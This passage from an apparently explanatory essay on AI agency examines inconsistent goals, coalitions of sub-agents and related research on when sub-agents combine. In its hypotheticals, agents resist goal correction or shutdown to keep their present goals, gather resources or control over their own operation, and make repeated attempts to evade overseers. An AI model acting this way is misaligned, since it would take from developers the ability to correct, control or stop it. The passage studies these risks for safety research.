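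| It cares only about its present goal | 0.6 × 30 = 18 | 0.6 × 20 = 12 |

If the agent cares about whichever goal it comes to have, it takes the money. It has no reason to prevent its goal from changing, since the money is worth 20 either way. An agent that is unsure of its future goals may thus have more reason than one with settled goals to gather resources that are useful for almost anything.

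If the agent cares only about its present goal, it takes the tool and would give up as much as 12 in value to keep that goal from changing, because that would raise the tool's value from 18 to 30. A developer's attempt to correct the goal threatens it in the same way, so the agent has the same reason to resist. Being open to reflection therefore makes an agent easier to correct only if it also accepts changes that it did not start.

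Such an agent can meet the finite-loss standard if its goals change only a limited number of times and each change wastes a limited amount. If changes keep coming but grow rarer, as with the trader whose new cycles arrived in rounds 1, 2, 4 and 8, it may meet only the vanishing-average standard. The worst case is an agent that alternates between two goals for ever. If it pays 5 to lock in its plans for each goal and 5 to undo them after switching to the other, it wastes money with every switch and meets none of the standards.

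### Coalitions of sub-agents

A single agent can also have conflicting goals at the same time. Ngo thinks that existing accounts of intelligent agency describe interactions between agents poorly, and most of the work he supervises aims to understand intelligence in multi-agent terms. On such a view, a single AI may be a coalition of sub-agents with different aims, like the company board whose votes formed a cycle.

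A coalition of sub-agents can be exploited if it decides by majority vote, because the votes can lead it through a cycle of swaps. Requiring unanimity prevents this if every sub-agent has a consistent ranking. The coalition then accepts a swap only when all of them prefer it, so each prefers the last result to the first, and the coalition never pays to end up where it started. It meets the zero-loss standard without having a single utility function, since it has no preference between options on which its members disagree.

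A coalition that gives each sub-agent a veto can miss gains. Suppose one sub-agent cares about speed and another about cost. One proposed change is worth 3 to the first and −1 to the second, and another is worth −1 to the first and 3 to the second. If the sub-agents vote on the changes separately, each change is vetoed, although both sub-agents would gain 2 if the coalition made both changes. John Wentworth, another researcher on AI agency, has analysed incomplete preferences in terms of sub-agents and argues that such preferences lead to dominated strategies. Sami Petersen disputes this conclusion.

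The sub-agents could do better in two obvious ways. They could pick a leader at random and let it decide everything. The leader would make only the change it likes, so each sub-agent could expect ½ × 3 − ½ × 1 = 1. Or they could bargain and accept both changes, gaining 2 each. A coalition that settles on a fixed bargain, such as accepting any change whose values add up to more than zero, acts as if it had a single utility function. Looking for missed gains can therefore unite a coalition's goals as well as make it more efficient.

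In *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, Lee, Kondor and Ngo offer one mathematical account of when sub-agents benefit from combining. They represent an agent as a probability distribution over outcomes and score each outcome by the logarithm of the probability the agent gives it. They combine agents by multiplying their probabilities, each raised to the power of that agent's weight, and rescaling the results to add up to 1.

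Multiplying agents' probabilities favours compromises more than averaging them does. Suppose one agent gives three outcomes probabilities of 0.6, 0.35 and 0.05, and a second, equally weighted agent gives them 0.05, 0.35 and 0.6. Averaging gives the middle outcome 35 per cent, while multiplying gives it about 50 per cent. Multiplying does not guarantee that both agents are better off. Lee and colleagues prove that a combination can benefit every member when there are three or more outcomes, but never when there are only two or when the agents average their probabilities. With two outcomes, the combined probability lies between the members' probabilities, so at least one member always gets less of the outcome it favours.

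*Hierarchical Agency* argues that AI safety still lacks a good mathematical theory of agents made of other agents, in which the whole is the same type of thing as its parts. A model in which agents vote and produce a contract does not meet this requirement, because a contract is not an agent. Without such a theory, forecasts about coalitions have to rest on informal reasoning.

Sub-agents probably agree most easily about acquiring resources. If one wants speed, another low cost and a third reliability, they disagree about how to spend a budget, but all of them can use a larger one. A coalition might therefore gather resources steadily even while its spending looked inconsistent. However, if a resource would strengthen some members against the others, those others would try to block its acquisition.

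Whether a coalition resists correction depends on what happens if it does nothing. Suppose the coalition acts only when its sub-agents are unanimous. If its owner sends a shutdown command that takes effect unless the coalition acts to stop it, one sub-agent that doesn't mind shutting down can prevent the others from resisting. But if the coalition has to act to shut itself down, one sub-agent that wants to continue can keep the whole system running. Developers who rely on internal disagreement for safety would have to make correction the default.

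### Room for limited goals, or only a delay

Tolerated inconsistency could be good for safety, because an AI that can accept some losses is under less pressure to merge its aims into one. Neither the finite-loss nor the vanishing-average standard sets a deadline for settling on a single goal, so the AI might do useful work for years with separate goals for separate tasks. Its developers could use that time to notice and correct the goals they dislike.

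But the losses might only slow the agent down. The agent whose losses stop after 50 periods stays about ten periods behind the consistent agent from then on, and its holdings grow just as fast. If the danger depends on how many resources an AI eventually controls, the losses delay it only briefly. And if an AI's divided goals cause losses every time it acts, a patient AI has a reason to unite them sooner.

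The risk of making an AI more coherent depends on why its behaviour is limited. If its only goal is to finish a particular report, removing its inconsistencies should help it finish the report with less waste, and AI Impacts's hypothesis that reformed agents resemble their earlier selves supports this. A system is more worrying if its behaviour is limited only because its aims obstruct each other. Suppose it takes one step toward more control over its own operation in 55 per cent of periods and one step back in the other 45 per cent, an average advance of 0.1 steps per period. If it resolves the conflict in favour of control, it advances 1 step per period, ten times as fast, though its developers may have seen nothing alarming in its earlier record.

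Inconsistency also gives poor protection against an act that has to succeed only once. The erratic failures that Hägele and colleagues measured might make an AI bad at evading its overseers. But an AI that tries 20 times, with an independent 10 per cent chance of success each time, has an 88 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. If overseers caught the first failed attempt and stopped the system, its chance would fall to 10 per cent.
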